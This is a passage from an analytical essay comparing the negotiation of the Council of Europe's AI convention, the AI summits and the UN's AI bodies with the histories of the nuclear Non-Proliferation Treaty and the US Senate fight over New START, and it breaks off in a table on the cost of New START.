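### How the drafts changed

The negotiators published or leaked enough drafts to show what happened to the text over two years.

| Draft | Private companies | National security | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|
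| June 2022 | Same scope as public bodies | Only defence excluded, though governments could restrict some individual rights for security reasons | A list of forbidden practices |
| January 2023 | Same scope, with duties tied largely to existing law | Only defence excluded | No list |
| July 2023 | Same scope | Exceptions to the principles only where existing law already allowed them | Governments must create a way to impose bans |
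| December 2023 | Three rival versions | Four rival versions | As in July, but not yet agreed |
| May 2024 | Each party chooses how to deal with them | No duty to apply the convention | Governments must assess whether they need bans |

The committee's chair proposed the strictest version, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022), which the campaign group Statewatch later published. It would have banned public authorities from using biometric data to infer people's emotions and restricted social scoring, in which people's access to services depends on a score for their behaviour. Public and private developers and users of risky systems would have had to take "all necessary" precautions. In comments that the Council of Europe (2022) compiled that September, one participant asked why "sufficient" precautions would not be acceptable and whether anyone had assessed the administrative burden.

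The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023) dropped the list of bans. It still covered companies, but in services such as health and housing, it required governments to hold them only to human rights duties they already had under existing law. The *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) kept a single scope for everyone.

By December 2023 the negotiators were openly divided. The Council of Europe (2023) published a draft that month with three versions of the article on scope. One applied the same rules to public authorities and companies. Another bound governments to apply the convention to public authorities, but asked them only to take "appropriate steps" on companies. The third had governments deal with the risks from companies "progressively". The draft doesn't name the countries behind each version, though the looser treatment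 of companies is widely attributed to the United States and some allies.

They settled the matter within about three months. The draft convention that PACE (2024) had received by late March already contained the compromise. Every party must address the risks from private companies, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. If a company uses AI to screen job applicants, a government that applies the principles directly must have measures to prevent discrimination and to let rejected applicants complain. A government that chooses other measures has more freedom, and the explanatory report says such measures may be voluntary.

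This flexibility helps in the United States, where a president might be able to carry out the duty concerning companies without asking Congress for a law. The explanatory report confirms that the duty doesn't necessarily require new legislation. The flexibility had to be in the text itself because the convention forbids reservations, with one exception for federal states. The US Senate couldn't have exempted companies by attaching a reservation when consenting to the treaty.

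The rival versions of the national security exemption in December differed mainly in how much each government could decide for itself. The narrower wording covered only activities to protect "essential" security interests, and only if they complied with international law. The broadest protected any measure that a government "determines" to be necessary, provided it was consistent with the government's international obligations. Under the final text, a party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This text drops the word "essential" and makes compliance with international law an "understanding" instead of a condition. But the negotiators didn't adopt the wording that would have let each government determine what its security requires.

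Like the United States, European governments had a reason to want this exemption. According to an EU text reproduced by EU Monitor, the EU's AI Act leaves out systems used exclusively for national security, which the EU treaties reserve to the member states. European governments could hardly have accepted more supervision from the Council of Europe than from the EU.

### The critics and the negotiators

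Critics' first main complaint was that the convention is weakest where much of the risk arises, because it is strict with governments but flexible about companies, which build the most powerful AI systems. Their second was that the security exemption puts whole activities outside the convention, including work by private contractors. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper from the Council's conference of non-governmental organisations, used the European Convention on Human Rights as its benchmark because every member state has to ratify it. That older convention lets governments limit some rights for security reasons, but they must justify each limit, and a court can reject the justification.

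In the explanatory report, the negotiators reply that the duty to address risks from private actors is binding and requires more than acknowledging those risks. They expect parties that choose other measures to do more as their own regulation develops. Security work must still respect human rights law, which requires any interference with rights to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The convention covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake, and it covers the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses. The Council's founding statute already excludes defence from the organisation's remit.

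The reply is convincing on defence, which the Council had no power to include. It is weaker on companies, because a government could meet a binding duty with a voluntary code, and nobody has the power under the convention to order it to do more. The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the treatment of public and private actors partly to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* is blunter and calls the exemptions the usual concessions needed to satisfy many nations.

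### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified. The convention enters into force at least three months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. Even if four more had ratified the next day, it couldn't have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

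Five ratifications is still a low threshold, and no single government can hold the convention up. Fifteen of the signatories are member states of the Council, and the convention needs three of them plus any one other signatory. If each of the 20 signatories that haven't ratified had only a 30% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the convention would still have about an 84% chance of taking effect. The disadvantage is that its first members could be the EU, Norway, Iceland, Montenegro and San Marino, none of which is home to a leading American or Chinese laboratory.

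Ratification has been slow even where there was little resistance. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which asked member governments to approve the convention, came nine months after the EU signed it, even though the EU already had its AI Act. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, 20 months after signing (Council of Europe, 2026). North Macedonia signed the same month, but officials there still had to analyse the convention and align national law with it, according to the news site Meta.mk.

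The American delay is more political. President Biden's administration signed the convention less than five months before leaving office, and Trump, whose officials reject global governance of AI, has little reason to ratify it. Britain's delay is harder to explain, but the hold-up is probably inside the government, since ratification there doesn't need a vote in Parliament. Japan and Canada have had less time to ratify because they signed in February 2025, five months after the others.

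None of these four governments has declared how it would treat private companies. Of the three parties that have filed declarations, Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine is the first state to choose "other appropriate measures", the option associated with Washington.

The other negotiators loosened the text, but they have so far received only an American signature in return, because the United States hasn't ratified the convention. The signature still has some value. Under general treaty law, a state that has signed shouldn't act to defeat the treaty's purpose, and American participation may have encouraged Japan or Canada to sign. But the concessions will stay in the text even if the convention never reaches the Senate, because every party must accept any amendment.

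### Summits where nobody had to ratify anything

While the Council was drafting its treaty, Britain started a series of AI summits that produced only political commitments. At the first, held at Bletchley Park, governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The convention's explanatory report lists the Bletchley Declaration among the texts that inspired the negotiators.

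| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes |

Support roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but as it grew, the focus of the summits shifted away from safety. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish how they would manage severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep those risks below set thresholds. In Paris, the French hosts gave more attention to investment and public benefit, and in New Delhi, the Indian hosts stressed access to AI and its economic uses.

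The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately cover national security. Changing the text to satisfy one of them might have made it less acceptable to the other. Japan and Canada signed the Council of Europe's convention on 11 February 2025, the day the Paris summit ended.

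In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy writer Anton Leicht thinks Britain lost control of the agenda because AI became too popular a subject: as more governments came to care about it, fewer were willing to follow Britain's focus on safety. His explanation fits the record. Legislators can't veto an agreement that doesn't need ratification, but each government still decides whether to endorse the text, so a host that wants 90 endorsements will leave out anything that would make governments refuse.

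The summits did have some lasting effects. Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing advanced models around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. The summit also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which has continued to appear. Neither the institutes nor the report needed the support of 90 countries, because a few governments paid for them and wanted the results themselves.

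### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN has the widest membership of any forum discussing AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies, neither of which can impose rules. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess evidence about AI and serve in a personal capacity. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments discuss policy, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

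The Trump administration objected anyway. A month after the resolution passed without a vote, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. American officials said the panel overstepped the UN's mandate.

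A panel of scientists can't restrict an American company, so the objection must be that a UN body's authoritative findings on risk could give other governments grounds for demanding rules. China has backed the UN route, where it has a seat and many friendly votes, and where the Council of Europe's test of shared values doesn't apply. The United States opposes UN bodies that China supports, but it signed the convention that excluded China, so the two leading AI powers have favoured different forums. Both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, which were non-binding.

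### Will Washington still pay for allies' support?

Leicht concludes from the failures of multilateral diplomacy that the United States is now unwilling to make even minor concessions to allies in return for small contributions to its agenda. During the Cold War, he says, Washington worked harder to win allies over, for example through Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Today the United States builds most of the leading models and could regulate them through its own institutions if it wanted to. It might want allies to help with export controls or host military bases, but it doesn't want them to do more about AI regulation. He therefore expects hard bargaining with one country at a time.

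Paris and the UN vote both support his view. So does New Delhi, where the United States signed a text that required nothing of it. The convention suggests that the pattern predates Trump. Under Biden, too, the other negotiators ended up with a much looser text than they started with. But Biden's officials kept negotiating and accepted a binding, though weak, duty concerning private companies.

The evidence against Leicht comes from deals in which Washington wanted something. In 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates buy large numbers of advanced AI chips, alongside promises of investment in the United States. So Washington will still give partners access to AI hardware when it values what they offer, but it hasn't valued their support for safety rules.

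An American government that did want worldwide limits would need that support. The middle powers, by which Leicht means countries other than the United States and China, have some leverage, though he says they have none. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and in 2023 Biden's officials had to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Leicht is probably right about this administration and about regulation, but his argument applies less to a president who has decided that limits are necessary and found that other countries could undermine them.

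His point about timing is harder to answer. He expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than diplomats can finish a treaty, and to reopen the bargain with each new worry. The convention's first draft dates from June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT, and the practices it forbade reflect the concerns of the time. The negotiators updated their definition of AI during the talks, but four years after that draft the treaty has no rules for general-purpose models and isn't in force. Its preamble does allow for further instruments on specific issues, and a separate protocol on advanced AI could bind only the states that joined it.

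Leicht wants governments to prepare for narrow agreements made quickly after a shock, such as a serious cyberattack or criminals obtaining a dangerous AI system. Experts would have short, modular proposals ready for leaders who may have to negotiate overnight. His model is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which addressed one danger from one country and won Chinese and Russian support, though he admits it didn't last. The approach also depends on the first disaster being small enough to learn from, and people who fear losing control of AI have little reason to assume it will be.

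## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: two superpowers agree, then West Germany and Japan must be won

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) divides countries into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and the treaty lets them keep their weapons as long as they don't pass them on. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that its civilian nuclear plants aren't supplying a weapons programme.

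The two superpowers wrote most of the treaty's text and gave up little under it. The countries that gave up the most had advanced nuclear industries but no bomb, especially West Germany and Japan. The treaty would have achieved little without them. Washington spent years winning them over, which Leicht thinks it would no longer do. Several drafts of AI treaties copy the NPT's structure. Much of the evidence on the negotiations comes from a once-secret official history, which the U.S. State Department (2018) released half a century later.

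### How Washington and Moscow reached one text

West Germany was the main obstacle from the start. NATO relied on American nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces, as PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of the NPT* (2025) explains. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 suggested that Soviet rockets would soon be able to reach American cities. West Germans began to doubt that an American president would risk those cities to defend theirs, and they asked for a say in how NATO would use its nuclear weapons.

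The United States proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet of about 25 ships with 200 nuclear missiles and crews from several NATO countries. It would have kept a veto over firing the missiles. American officials hoped the fleet would remove West Germany's reason to build a bomb, but Soviet leaders thought it would bring the West Germans closer to having one. The Soviet leaders refused any treaty that would allow the fleet.

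According to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American defence research group CNA, the two governments ended this dispute by agreeing, between 1964 and 1966, to preserve NATO's existing nuclear arrangements and deny West Germany an independent nuclear force. President Johnson let the fleet plan lapse, and NATO set up a Nuclear Planning Group in which West German ministers could discuss strategy without controlling any weapons. Finding West Germany a role of this kind was essential to the breakthrough of 1966–67, according to Unredacted's *New Digital National Security Archive Document Collection Covers Nonproliferation Policy* (2019).

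In the autumn of 1966, US Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko looked for treaty language. According to the Soviet account of their talks, *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Wilson Center, 1966), Rusk suggested that both sides drop their old wording and find a new one. He said he hadn't yet discussed this approach with America's allies, and asked the Soviets to keep it strictly confidential.

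The resulting articles forbid the nuclear powers to transfer weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". That ruled out a jointly owned fleet, but American law already prohibited such transfers, so Washington gave up little by accepting the ban. The articles don't mention American weapons stationed in Europe under American control, or consultation among allies about using them.

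This silence was deliberate. In April 1967, American officials gave the Soviets their interpretation, which allowed both practices, and the Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, made no comment. Rusk later assured a leading West German politician that there would be no treaty if Moscow rejected the interpretation. But to avoid provoking a reply, Washington kept the interpretation from the public until the Senate hearings and discouraged West Germany from asking Moscow about it. West Germany's disarmament commissioner, Swidbert Schnippenkötter, described the ambiguity as "a quite conscious dissent" between the superpowers, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*.

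On 24 August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. They left Article III, on inspections, blank because they couldn't yet agree on who would inspect nuclear plants in Western Europe. US Secretary of State Dean Rusk later told Brazil's foreign minister that the two superpowers could have concluded a treaty long before if they had only needed to satisfy each other. He was probably right, since even their own dispute had been largely about West Germany.

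### Inspectors, fuel and trade secrets

Some of the objections came from industry. The six members of the European Community already had their own nuclear inspectorate, Euratom. France belonged to it but had its own bomb and didn't intend to sign the NPT. If IAEA inspections weakened or replaced Euratom's, French plants might escape inspection altogether while their West German and Italian competitors did not. Roberto Gaja, a senior Italian diplomat, warned American officials that nuclear investment would then flow to France, but they doubted it.

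Japanese companies planned to build many power stations and fuel plants in the 1970s. Takeda's *Japan and the Creation of the NPT Regime* describes how the country's nuclear trade association formed a committee on the treaty in July 1967. By October it had concluded that inspections should be impartial and consistent between inspectors, and should not disrupt civilian work. Companies also feared that inspectors would learn their industrial secrets.

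American and Japanese experts discussed these fears in Tokyo that November. The Japanese wanted a thorough review of the IAEA's rules, because the treaty would apply them to Japan's whole nuclear programme. The Americans preferred gradual improvement and said inspections had caused no such problems in their own plants. Japan also asked whether a ban on "nuclear explosive devices" would cover advanced reactors. The United States replied that it would not, even if a reactor released its energy suddenly by accident.

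Officials could answer most of these complaints with a definition, an inspection procedure or a promise about fuel supplies, but the objections about security and status were harder to answer.

### Security and rank

Konrad Adenauer, who as chancellor had renounced the production of nuclear weapons in West Germany in 1954, called the treaty "the Morgenthau Plan squared", after a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. When he died in April 1967, American officials wrote a briefing paper for Johnson's trip to the funeral, *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (National Security Archive, 1967). The paper traced West German problems with the treaty to "one basic unspoken consideration", their reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons for ever while the Soviet Union still blocked German reunification.

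The fiercest opponent in the government was Franz Josef Strauß, the finance minister and leader of the CSU, a conservative Bavarian party. In *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger* (1967), he wrote that the treaty would reduce Germany to the object of a "super-cartel of the world powers" and end Europe's hopes of political union. He had long wanted a European nuclear force. American analysts estimated that about 70 members of parliament from the CSU and its larger partner, the CDU, opposed the treaty because it might prevent such a force, according to a paper held by the Wilson Center. The foreign minister, Willy Brandt, thought this concern unimportant because a united Europe wouldn't be bound by promises made before it existed.

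Japan's main security worry was China, which tested its first bomb in 1964. Takeda reports that in December 1966 the foreign ministry insisted that the treaty allow Japan to admit American nuclear weapons in an emergency and to consult Washington about them. Another ministry paper advised against building a Japanese bomb, because it would signal distrust of American protection and so weaken the alliance. But the same paper called for the treaty to have a limited term, so that Japan could change its policy later.

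Many Japanese also resented the treaty's two classes of membership. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Outline of Arguments For and Against Japan's NPT Ratification* (1974) included the complaint that the treaty would make the nuclear powers' superior position permanent. Takezo Shimoda, the ambassador in Washington, had argued in July 1969 that Japan could trade its signature for better terms in other negotiations, including those on the return of Okinawa, then under American rule. He also thought that if Japan and West Germany stayed out, their ability to build bombs might help them press the nuclear powers to disarm.

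West Germany and Japan both valued the option of building a bomb, though neither was about to build one. American intelligence judged in 1966 that West Germany could produce enough material for a weapon within two years, according to the National Security Archive.

### What the superpowers offered

| Concession | What it provided | Whom it was mainly meant to win |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards through Euratom | States may negotiate inspections with the IAEA as a group | West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands |
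| Peaceful technology | Members may develop civilian nuclear power and share in trade | Japan, West Germany, Italy, and developing countries |
| 25-year term | A conference then decides how long to extend the treaty | West Germany, Italy and Japan |
| Disarmament pledge | Members must negotiate on disarmament in good faith | Non-aligned states such as India, as well as Japan |
| Alliance guarantees | American protection and consultation with allies continue | West Germany and Japan |

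Inspections took the most work to negotiate. The Soviets dismissed Euratom's system as "self-inspection". West Germany and Italy wanted the IAEA to verify Euratom's checks instead of repeating them. On 1 September 1967, the Soviet negotiator Roshchin offered wording under which states could reach agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". This let Euratom negotiate for its members without being named in the treaty. West Germany still called the offer a considerable step backward from the American draft. Italy worried that the IAEA's own inspections would apply automatically if Euratom had not reached an agreement with the IAEA within two years.

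The Soviets accepted revised American wording in January 1968, along with a formal assurance that any agreement must enable the IAEA to confirm that nobody was diverting material to weapons. The treaty left the details to later talks between the IAEA and Euratom. American officials advised the Euratom countries to sign but not ratify until those talks succeeded, because a formal reservation would encourage other countries to attach their own.

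Non-nuclear states also complained that they alone had to accept inspections, but Moscow refused to open Soviet plants. The United States and Britain offered to open their civilian plants instead. This did little for disarmament, since both countries could still make weapons elsewhere. But it meant American companies couldn't gain as easily from the burden inspections placed on their West German and Japanese competitors.

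The right to peaceful technology reassured industry but left a gap in the treaty. When Australia asked how close a member could legally come to a bomb, Washington replied in May 1968 that a member could enrich uranium and stockpile fissile material for peaceful purposes under inspection, but could not build a prototype bomb. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) show that American officials privately warned that a country could legally come close to having a bomb ("nuclear pregnancy"), then withdraw and build weapons quickly. American officials did refuse to let other countries develop nuclear explosives for peaceful uses such as digging canals. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Brazil's foreign minister that he couldn't see how a device that could move a mountain differed from one that could destroy a city.

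The August 1967 draft had no time limit. West Germany thought even the 25 years in the new draft "rather long", partly because members could leave NATO from 1969 and might lose its protection while the NPT still bound them. The United States had wanted each member to have an explicit right to leave after 25 years, but the Soviets removed it, so a majority would decide on an extension. A member can also withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the superpowers lost nothing by accepting the time limit.

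The treaty's disarmament pledge names no specific measures because Washington and Moscow couldn't agree on which to include. Sweden won firmer wording and the possibility of a review conference every five years, but India and Brazil wanted much more. Japan's foreign ministry told sceptics at home that Japanese lobbying had helped produce both the pledge and the conferences.

Promises of protection had to satisfy countries with different needs. The Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, proposed a ban on using nuclear weapons against treaty members that had none on their territory. This appealed to non-aligned states but would have left out West Germany, where the United States kept many nuclear weapons, and Washington rejected it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain instead promised action through the UN Security Council if a nuclear power attacked or threatened a non-nuclear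 member. West Germany also wanted the US president to declare that American forces would stay ready to defend Europe for as long as the allies wished. American officials offered only to reaffirm existing NATO commitments.

### An election changes West Germany's answer

By January 1968, Schnippenkötter considered the inspection article largely satisfactory as a basis for further talks. West Germany then asked for more "flexibility" in the treaty. The acting head of the US arms control agency suspected that the Germans didn't know what they meant by the word and were using it as cover for further demands.

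He had some reason for suspicion. According to the Wilson Center's documents, some West German opponents avoided refusing directly by asking what a "good" treaty would look like, while implying that nobody could achieve one. Concessions are unlikely to win over people who use this tactic, because they can always think of another improvement. But not all the requests were pretexts, since West Germany did depend on American protection and had no seat on the Geneva committee.

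The chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger of the CDU, led a coalition that included both the CSU and Brandt's Social Democrats. In July 1968 Brandt urged him to sign the treaty by early autumn, arguing that the credibility of West Germany's policy of easing tensions depended on it. The Soviet Union crushed the reform movement in Czechoslovakia that August, and the dispute in Bonn worsened. Strauß told party colleagues that he would end the CSU's alliance with the CDU in parliament if the government prepared to sign. Kiesinger put off the decision until after the next election.

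The election of September 1969 allowed Brandt to form a government with the liberal Free Democrats, leaving the CDU and CSU in opposition. He signed the treaty on 28 November, with a declaration of West Germany's conditions. The text hadn't changed since the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, but Strauß no longer had a seat in the cabinet. In Putnam's terms, the election had widened West Germany's win-set.

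Ratification took much longer. Euratom and the IAEA agreed on inspections in 1973, and the West German parliament voted on the treaty in February 1974. West Germany completed ratification on 2 May 1975, together with Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Disagreement within the coalition had delayed the signature, but industrial concerns about inspections caused much of the later delay.

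### Japan signs, then waits six years

Japan signed the treaty on 3 February 1970, according to the foreign ministry's account in *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Wilson Center, 1975). The treaty was about to enter into force, and the ministry believed that if Japan joined later, it would have to sign and ratify at the same time. Signing early let Japan postpone the harder decision of whether to ratify. The governing Liberal Democratic Party agreed to sign on condition that Japan would examine the treaty carefully before ratifying.

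The Soviets had already offered Japan an inducement by letting it join the Geneva disarmament committee. According to a Japanese document held by the Wilson Center, this was an attempt to get Japan to sign the treaty, and Moscow would probably value Japan's views less once it had signed.

Tokyo said publicly that it would ratify after the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament. According to The Japan Times' *Japan refused to promise NPT passage in '73 statement with U.S* (2008), declassified papers show that the government was really delaying to avoid upsetting hawks in its own party who favoured a Japanese bomb. In 1973 it rejected an American request to mention ratification in a joint statement. More disarmament might have removed the government's stated reason for waiting, but it wouldn't have satisfied the hawks.

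The inspection problem was easier to solve. In 1969 Japan had demanded that the nuclear powers accept the same inspections as everyone else. The United States strongly resisted, so Japan asked instead for the same treatment as Euratom, as The Japan Times' *U.S. clashed over IAEA inspections in 1960s* (2012) reported. The IAEA made significant concessions in the talks that followed, and one of its negotiators warned that Japan would face substantial consequences if it still failed to ratify.

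India's nuclear test in May 1974 made it harder for Japan to keep delaying ratification. *The Smiling Buddha effect*, a scholarly article on the response to the test, argues that pressure from the United States and Canada led Italy, Japan and South Korea to ratify soon afterwards. Japan's foreign ministry listed the supply of American enriched uranium among its reasons to ratify early. Pressure over fuel could also help the treaty's opponents. In 1967, Strauß had called a reported threat to West Germany's supply "American blackmail" and used it as an argument against signing.

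Takeo Miki became Japan's prime minister in December 1974 and announced the next month that he would ratify the treaty. Liberal Democratic politicians wanted a new American promise to defend Japan. The foreign ministry had hesitated to ask for one, partly because ratification might then look like the result of American pressure. But the foreign minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, discussed the wording of such a promise in Washington in April 1975, and Miki planned to confirm it there that summer.

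The Seirankai, a conservative group in the governing party, remained opposed, mainly because they disliked Japan's existing policy of keeping nuclear weapons off its territory. The government submitted the treaty to the Diet in April 1975, but resistance within the party delayed the decision. Both houses approved the treaty in the spring of 1976, while a bribery scandal involving the aircraft maker Lockheed distracted their members, and Japan ratified it on 8 June.

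### In force without West Germany and Japan

The NPT entered into force on 5 March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. The 40 did not have to include West Germany or Japan. The United States had resisted an Italian proposal that would have required 80 ratifications, including those of the ten countries with the largest capacity for nuclear power.

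American officials calculated that such a rule could give eleven countries a veto and that several of them might never agree to a treaty. Of the eleven, only East Germany and Sweden ratified before March 1970. Four more followed in 1975, Japan in 1976, Switzerland in 1977 and South Africa in 1991. India and Israel never joined, so a treaty that needed all eleven still wouldn't be in force. With a veto, some of these countries might have won better terms and joined sooner, but they would also have had more reason to hold out. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has a rule much like Italy's.

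West Germany still had a kind of veto in practice. According to *West Germany's Signature of the NPT* (Goroku, 2018), Moscow made West Germany's signature a condition of its own ratification, and Washington wanted to ratify together with Moscow. The text didn't require West Germany to ratify, but the treaty couldn't take effect until Moscow was confident that West Germany would at least sign. This helps explain why the treaty took effect 20 months after it opened for signature. Anyone designing an AI agreement would need to consider such informal conditions as well as the number of ratifications the text requires.

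The treaty also began without binding some of the states it was most meant to restrain. Other countries kept their options open too. In 1968, Australian officials asked Washington how far they could go towards a weapon, so that they wouldn't be behind if India or Japan suddenly left the treaty. Neither West Germany nor Japan built a bomb during the delay, but both had other commitments, including West Germany's 1954 promise, and relied on American protection, so it's hard to say how much the treaty itself restrained them.

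### India, Pakistan and Israel

India had wanted the nuclear powers to disarm and feared China, which had the bomb and rejected the treaty. India's leading nuclear official, Vikram Sarabhai, complained that the treaty would leave China free to build more weapons without assuring India of help against an attack. In April 1968, an Indian cabinet committee decided not to sign the existing draft. The American embassy attributed the decision entirely to domestic politics, which seems too simple given the Chinese threat.

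The United States chose not to wait for India. Henry Owen, the State Department's chief policy planner, had warned that meeting India's objections might take as long as meeting West Germany's, and thought the treaty could survive without India. American officials focused on stopping the sceptics from organising a campaign against it. Brazil's foreign minister said in May 1968 that his country wouldn't try to recruit opponents, though it still disliked the treaty. The next month, the UN General Assembly endorsed the text by 95 votes to 4, Time magazine reported.

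Pakistan, which saw India as its main enemy, also stayed out. Israel had promised only that it wouldn't be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Rusk urged Israel's foreign minister to support the treaty, arguing that Israel would give up only the doubtful benefit of an undeclared nuclear deterrent and would help keep nuclear weapons from its neighbours. Israel never signed. It is widely believed to have nuclear weapons but has never confirmed having them. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

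American intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had reasons to become nuclear powers. Only five more have built weapons since then, and one, South Africa, gave them up, according to History News Network's *40th Anniversary of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*. North Korea, the fifth, joined the treaty and later announced its withdrawal. The treaty may have helped keep the number low, but so may American alliances and the cost of a weapons programme.

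Countries that stayed out also lost less than they might have. In 1967 Japan wanted the treaty to ban nuclear exports to non-members, to give them more reason to join. The final text let members supply non-members as long as the IAEA could inspect the material. The device India tested in 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied before the treaty existed. The main exporters began to tighten their rules together only after that test.

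The NPT could remain useful with three states outside it because their weapons threatened mainly their neighbours and rivals, and most other countries still had good reasons not to build a bomb. An AI agreement could also work with some countries outside it if they lacked the chips to train dangerous systems, or if any harm stayed within their region. It would be much less useful against the risk of losing control of an AI system, since a single country outside it might be enough to endanger everyone.

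## New START and the nuclear test ban in the US Senate

The US Senate consented to the NPT by 83 votes to 15, but two later nuclear treaties met much more resistance. In 1999, senators rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a worldwide ban on nuclear explosions that more than 150 countries had signed. In December 2010, they approved New START, a treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, after eight months of bargaining. Democratic presidents had signed both treaties, both needed the votes of two thirds of the senators present, and Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, led the opposition to both.

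A treaty's chances in the Senate depended more on whether senators trusted the president who had signed it, and whether he had enough time and money to win over those who didn't, than on whether it was with one country or 150. The NPT had many parties and passed easily, while SALT II, a 1979 treaty with the Soviet Union alone, never reached a vote.

### Bargaining with Senator Kyl

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START on 8 April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers) and restored inspections that had lapsed in December 2009. The cuts were modest, and neither country had to destroy any warheads, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approval of New START Moves Nuclear Arms Control Forward* pointed out. President Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia (SORT) had allowed up to 2,200 warheads and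 had no inspection system of its own, yet the Senate had approved it 95 to 0. Obama's officials expected a similarly easy vote on New START.

Kyl, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, made it clear early on that his support would depend on a larger budget for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. The treaty didn't restrict these facilities. Other Republicans were content to let him negotiate for them. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) counts at least 30 exchanges between him and the administration from August 2009 to November 2010. When Obama submitted the treaty in May 2010, he also sent Congress a plan to spend $80 billion on the weapons complex over ten years.

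Senators held more than 20 hearings and briefings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START*. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty in September, but the full Senate put off its vote until after the November elections, in which the Republicans gained six seats. Officials flew to Arizona to offer Kyl more money. On 16 November he said he didn't think the Senate could finish with the treaty before the new members arrived.

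Obama could wait for the new Senate or try to win without Kyl. If he had waited, the treaty would probably have failed. Democrats and their independent allies would hold 53 seats in January, so they would need 14 Republicans for a two-thirds majority of the full Senate. Thirteen Republicans voted for the treaty in December, but three of them were about to leave the Senate. The other ten Republicans and the 53 members of the Democratic caucus would have made 63 votes, four short of the 67 required.

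Obama went ahead, with public support from Republicans who had run foreign policy under earlier presidents. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Budget More Than Enough to Maintain Arsenal and Modernize Complex*, the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories wrote on 1 December that the latest spending plan gave "adequate support" to the arsenal. The Senate voted 66 to 32 to begin debate, which suggested the treaty was close to having the votes it needed.

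Opponents then proposed changes to the treaty's text. The majority rejected them all, because Russia would have had to agree to any change. But senators added demands to their own resolution of consent, which binds only the US president. On 21 December, Lamar Alexander, the third-ranking Republican, announced his support, and several colleagues quickly followed.

The final vote the next day was 71 to 26. The Congressional Record (2010) shows that three Republicans were absent, so the treaty needed 65 of the 97 votes cast and passed with six to spare. All 58 Democrats and independents voted yes, so it needed only seven Republican votes. If the three absent Republicans had voted no, it would have needed 67 votes and passed with four to spare.

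### What consent cost

Obama's side payment was much smaller than the $85 billion usually cited, which was the entire ten-year budget for the weapons complex. Any president would have spent most of that money. How much Obama added depends on what one assumes he would have spent without the treaty.

| What is counted | Amount over ten years |
|---|---|
| The whole plan for the weapons complex, 2011–2020 | About $85–86 billion |
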